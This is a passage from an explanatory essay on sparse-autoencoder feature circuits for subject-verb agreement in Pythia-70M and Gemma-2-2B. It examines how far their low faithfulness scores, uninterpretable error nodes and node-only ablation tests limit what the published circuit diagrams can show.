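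The list of nodes in a circuit probably varies more with the scoring method than the circuit's faithfulness score does. Researchers using two different methods can find circuits that both reproduce agreement but share few nodes. An error node that appears in only one of these circuits may still affect the verb, but whether it appears in a published diagram depends partly on which method the researchers used.

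## What a small circuit with large error contributions explains

The circuits people inspect are much smaller than those with high faithfulness. Marks and colleagues published labelled diagrams of two circuits for agreement across a relative clause, one with 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and one with 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both have a faithfulness of 0.21. They had to label the features by hand, so they tuned the node threshold to get a small circuit with faithfulness still above 0.2.

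That score is low. If m averages 3 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit, the annotated circuit has an m of 0.63. Its odds in favour of the correct verb are then less than 2 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for the full model.

Marks and colleagues describe the same two-pathway algorithm in both models. In one pathway, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms in general. The other pathway also detects the number, then moves that information to the end of the relative clause using features that mark where such phrases begin and end. Gemma also uses the noun phrase trackers described earlier.

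About 17 of the 86 nodes in Pythia's circuit appear to be error nodes, based on the counts in the paper's summary diagram. Each contains 512 numbers, so together they hold about 8,700 numbers that nobody can label. The other 69 nodes are interpretable features, each a single number. Marks and colleagues placed some of the errors in groups such as "noun number detection" based only on their position or the features around them, and left errors out of the groups when the label was ambiguous. An error's place in the number-detection group is therefore not evidence that it detects number.

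### Why 86 nodes score so much less than 100

The same paper claims that about 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 do in Gemma-2-2B. This is easy to accept for Gemma, since 223 is less than half of 500, but it seems odd that 14 extra nodes would make such a difference in Pythia.

The claim about 100 nodes is about an average over all four templates, while 0.21 is the score for one template at one threshold. If the prepositional-phrase circuit also scored 0.21, the simple and within-clause circuits would need to average 0.79 to bring the overall mean to 0.5. That is possible because the subject is right next to the verb in those two templates, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's grammatical number across other words.

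The two node counts may also not be comparable. The faithfulness scores exclude the first third of each circuit, and Marks and colleagues don't say whether the 100 nodes include any from that part. The 86 nodes in the annotated circuit include some, since the number detectors begin at the token embeddings. If the 100 nodes all come from the scored part, counting the annotated circuit the same way would give considerably fewer than 86.

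Marks and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. Their text also gives no faithfulness scores for the other templates' annotated circuits, so it doesn't show whether relative clauses are unusually hard or all circuits this small score poorly.

The annotated circuits include the error nodes that passed the threshold, so the low score doesn't come from removing the errors. The circuits omit every node whose average score fell below the threshold, readable or not. A hundred omitted nodes scoring 0.05 each could matter more in total than ten included nodes scoring 0.3 each.

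### What the evidence says about the labelled features

A reader could take any of these claims from the diagrams:

- The labelled features take part in agreement.
- The model needs them.
- They are enough to produce agreement.
- The diagram shows how the subject's number reaches the verb.

There is good evidence that the features take part in the model's choice of verb form, because giving one of them its counterfactual value shifts the model's preference towards the other form. By the same test, the error nodes take part too. The circuit search only estimates these shifts, but Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs from the relative-clause dataset and found that integrated gradients worked well. The features' labels are less certain than their effects, and the researchers acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and with the task.

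The model seems to need the features as a group, but it can easily do without some individual features. A node that barely passes Pythia's threshold changes m by 0.1, so swapping it would reduce a preference of 20:1 to about 18:1. However, ablating only a few of the nodes eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place. Those nodes were the most influential features, so the result doesn't show that the model needs all 69 of the labelled ones in Pythia.

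The circuit's features are not enough to explain the effect. Even with its error nodes included and the model's early layers left intact during the test, the circuit reproduces only a fifth of it. Marks and colleagues give no score for the labelled features alone, but it would probably be lower, given how badly circuits of all sizes did without the residual-stream errors.

A narrower claim does hold in Gemma, where the few features that Kutsyk and colleagues restored were enough for the remaining layers to choose the verb. But the researchers copied those features' activations from an intact run, and the model could not compute them without the reconstruction errors.

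### The arrows in the diagram

The claim about how number reaches the verb depends on the edges, which are the least tested part of the diagram. The faithfulness test removes only nodes, so all the connections between the remaining nodes keep working, including those the diagram omits. The score of 0.21 therefore reflects only the choice of nodes.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much this can matter. They searched five Pythia models for circuits of attention heads and MLPs on a copying task, in which the model must continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They scored each circuit once with all the outgoing connections of its nodes and once with only the connections the search had selected. Keeping all the outgoing connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

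Feature circuits may be less sensitive to this, but nobody seems to have run the stricter test on the annotated agreement circuits. In the earlier result for neurons in Llama, it took about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. This suggests that the few edges in a readable diagram would not reproduce much of the behavior alone.

### Following the number through an error node

In "The girls that the assistants hate", features at "girls" detect a plural noun. The errors that matter most in Gemma's diagram are then at "that" and "hate", the last token. According to Kutsyk and colleagues, the errors at "that" strongly influence attention features at "hate" and then fade. The chain of errors described earlier is also at "hate" and leads to the error at layer 17, which feeds the "plural subject" feature at layer 18. Later features promote the plural verb.

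So the account starts with a feature for plural nouns and ends with a feature for plural subjects, with error nodes in between. Kutsyk and colleagues began their study with the idea that a circuit gives context to a node we can't interpret, because it shows what influences the node and what the node influences. Finding plural features both before and after an error node suggests but does not prove that the node passes on plural information.

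For an error node, that inference isn't safe. The weight of an edge from node u to node d is

w(u → d) = ∇m(d) · Δd,

where Δd is the estimated change in d when u takes its counterfactual value and any nodes in between stay fixed. If d is an error, this is a dot product of two long vectors. The edge into the error and the edge out of it can depend on entirely different parts of the error.

Suppose the error has two coordinates, ε₁ and ε₂, both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. An earlier node u determines ε₁, and something else determines ε₂. A later feature f copies ε₂, and ε₁ reaches the output by another route, so that

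m = ε₁ + 2f.

The gradient of m with respect to the error is (1, 2). Swapping u changes the error by (−1, 0), so the edge from u to the error has a weight of −1. Swapping the whole error changes f by −1, which lowers m by 2, so the edge from the error to f has a weight of −2. The diagram contains a strong path from u through the error to f, even though swapping u doesn't change f.

In a linear model, this couldn't happen with a feature in the middle, because a feature is one number, so anything that changes it also changes whatever depends on it. (Averaging over many sentence pairs can still produce misleading paths if one edge is strong on some pairs and the next edge is strong on others.) An error node therefore leaves part of the circuit unlabeled, and we also can't infer from an arrow into it and an arrow out of it that the first node affects the last.

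The layer-17 error differs between singular and plural subjects, and part of this difference affects the plural-subject feature. The diagram doesn't show which earlier nodes supplied that part, or whether it depends on the number of any subject or only on particular nouns. It also gives no basis for predicting mistakes. If a feature is labelled "plural noun", we can check what it does on "scissors" or "team" and work out which verb form the model should then choose, but the error doesn't suggest a test like this.

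Researchers could interpret part of the error, though. The gradient of the plural-subject feature with respect to the layer-17 error defines a single direction in the error's 2,304-dimensional space. Researchers could measure the error's component along that direction on ordinary text and look for a pattern, as they do when they label features. Nobody seems to have tried this. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest instead tracing how the errors at layers 11 to 18 influence much later nodes, because so far the edge weights mostly connect neighbouring nodes.

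### Where attention moves the number

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) gives a somewhat different account of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, by studying its attention heads. It used activation patching, which computes indirect effects exactly instead of estimating them, and identified one head in layer 19 as crucial for encoding the subject's number in both English and Spanish. The older Gemma 2B has a head with a similar function in layer 13.

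In the feature diagram, however, attention moves the subject's number to the last token at layer 16, and the plural-subject feature is active at layer 18, before the layer-19 head has run. Both accounts can be right if several heads move the number at different layers. This might also explain why Kutsyk and colleagues recovered much more of the effect when they restored features at layers 18 and 19 rather than at layer 18 alone. They suggested that some features finish forming at layer 19, but a head that moves the number again at that layer would produce a similar result.

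The two studies used different sentences, so the comparison is rough. Ablating the layer-19 head on the relative-clause sentences would show how well the model can make the verb agree with its subject using information that arrived in earlier layers.

### What the two templates share

The most useful finding from the annotated circuits may be that the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features. Marks and colleagues report this overlap in both Pythia and Gemma. Many of the shared features detect the start of either kind of phrase, so the models seem to process "that the managers like" and "near the cars" in much the same way, as material between a subject and its verb.

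This overlap can't be a coincidence, because a Pythia SAE has 32,768 features and a Gemma Scope SAE has 16,384, so two unrelated selections of a few dozen would hardly ever coincide. The finding also holds if the circuits are incomplete, since their most influential readable parts are largely the same even if each circuit accounts for only a fifth of the effect.

The exact percentage is harder to interpret, because the circuits have different thresholds:

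| Template | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Across a relative clause | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Simple | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Within a relative clause | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In Gemma, the threshold for the prepositional-phrase circuit is almost seven times as high as for the relative-clause circuit, so the prepositional-phrase circuit is probably much smaller. Suppose it has 60 features, the relative-clause circuit has 200, and 52 are in both. The overlap is then 87% of the smaller circuit but 26% of the larger one. Marks and colleagues don't say how they calculated their overlap figure.

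They also don't say whether it includes error nodes. The word "features" suggests that it doesn't, and leaving them out would be right. Pythia has only 19 possible error nodes per token position, so two circuits can easily share some. Even then, a shared error node would show only that something unreadable matters at the same site in both templates, and it could be different information in each.

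One could also test whether the uninterpretable reconstruction errors are shared between constructions. The test would take the last-token error from a sentence with a prepositional phrase and put it into a relative-clause sentence whose subject has the same number. If the error has the same function in both, the model should still prefer the verb form that agrees with the subject.

Marks and colleagues found less overlap with the circuits for simple agreement and agreement within a relative clause. This matches the two mechanisms that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2, but a difference between two circuits is weaker evidence than a similarity. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. The search returned different circuits for rare and common words. On the copying task, it returned different circuits even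 when they repeated the search with words of the same frequency.

The differences hardly affected how well the circuits worked. Circuits found on one group of words also worked on the others, and the connections common to most groups recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same result in all five Pythia models. The tests can detect a real difference, since they did so in small models trained to follow two separate rules. These circuits were made of whole components, and Bayat Makou and colleagues say they didn't test for differences between features inside a component. But the method also applies to feature circuits. Running the simple-agreement circuit on relative-clause sentences, with the positions matched up, would be better evidence of whether the mechanisms differ than counting shared nodes.

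### Other nouns and other sentences

The test sentences contain nouns that Marks and colleagues didn't use to find the circuits. But the scores exclude the early layers, which process these new nouns, so the complete route from an unfamiliar noun to the verb remains untested.

The circuits are defined only for sentences that fit the templates, because each node belongs to a fixed token position. In "The tall girls that the assistants hate", adding "tall" moves every later word one place to the right, so the circuit as defined no longer applies. The same features might well play the same role in their new positions, but the published scores don't test this. The Gemma 9B study used a circuit for a programming task to construct examples that misled the full model. A similar test of the agreement circuits on new sentence types would be informative.

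One of Gemma's trackers, at layer 12, is active throughout a noun phrase with a plural head, except on a singular phrase inside it. In "The girls that the assistant hates", it would be inactive on at least part of the clause, where the singular noun could mislead the model. Something else then has to preserve the plural, either attention to an earlier token or perhaps the reconstruction error. An average over all sentences hides whether the model relies more on errors in the harder cases, where the two nouns differ in number. Comparing the errors' scores on those sentences with their scores on sentences where the nouns match would show this.

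### When the average circuit misses the important feature

Averaging can also exclude features that matter a lot on a few sentences. In one spelling task, for example, a Gemma model with two billion parameters is given the first letters of a few words and asked for the first letter of another, which is always "E". Researchers scored the SAE features at layer 5 by how much they favoured "E" over the other letters. Across 5,000 prompts, two features scored about ten times as high on average as any other, so a small circuit would naturally keep those two.

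On about 20% of the prompts, however, a different feature scored highest. The researchers counted these prompts as failures of the two-feature circuit. To check whether the missing feature was just a variant of the main two, they measured the cosine similarity between the features' directions, which is zero when the directions are perpendicular. The similarity exceeded 0.025 in only 6% of the failures, compared with nearly a quarter of all features. So in most failures, the most important feature pointed in a direction unrelated to the main two.

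This small study covered one task and one layer. The researchers identified the failures from attribution scores and didn't report running the two-feature circuit, so we don't know how often it would have given the wrong letter.

The agreement circuits could fail in the same way. Suppose a feature changes m by 2 on 4% of the sentence pairs, perhaps those with one noun, and does nothing on the rest. Its average score is 0.08, below Pythia's threshold of 0.1, so the circuit omits it even though it is decisive for those sentences. Some of the missing 79% may therefore consist of readable features that matter only occasionally.

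The average of 0.21 doesn't show whether this happens. The circuit might reproduce a fifth of the effect on every sentence, or nearly all of it on a fifth of the sentences and none on the rest. The uneven pattern is plausible because the much larger Gemma circuit worked on about half of the prompts. Ranking the features separately on the sentences where a circuit fails would show whether the circuit is missing a readable feature for those sentences. If an error node ranked high and no feature did, the failure would come from the part of the model that the SAEs don't capture.
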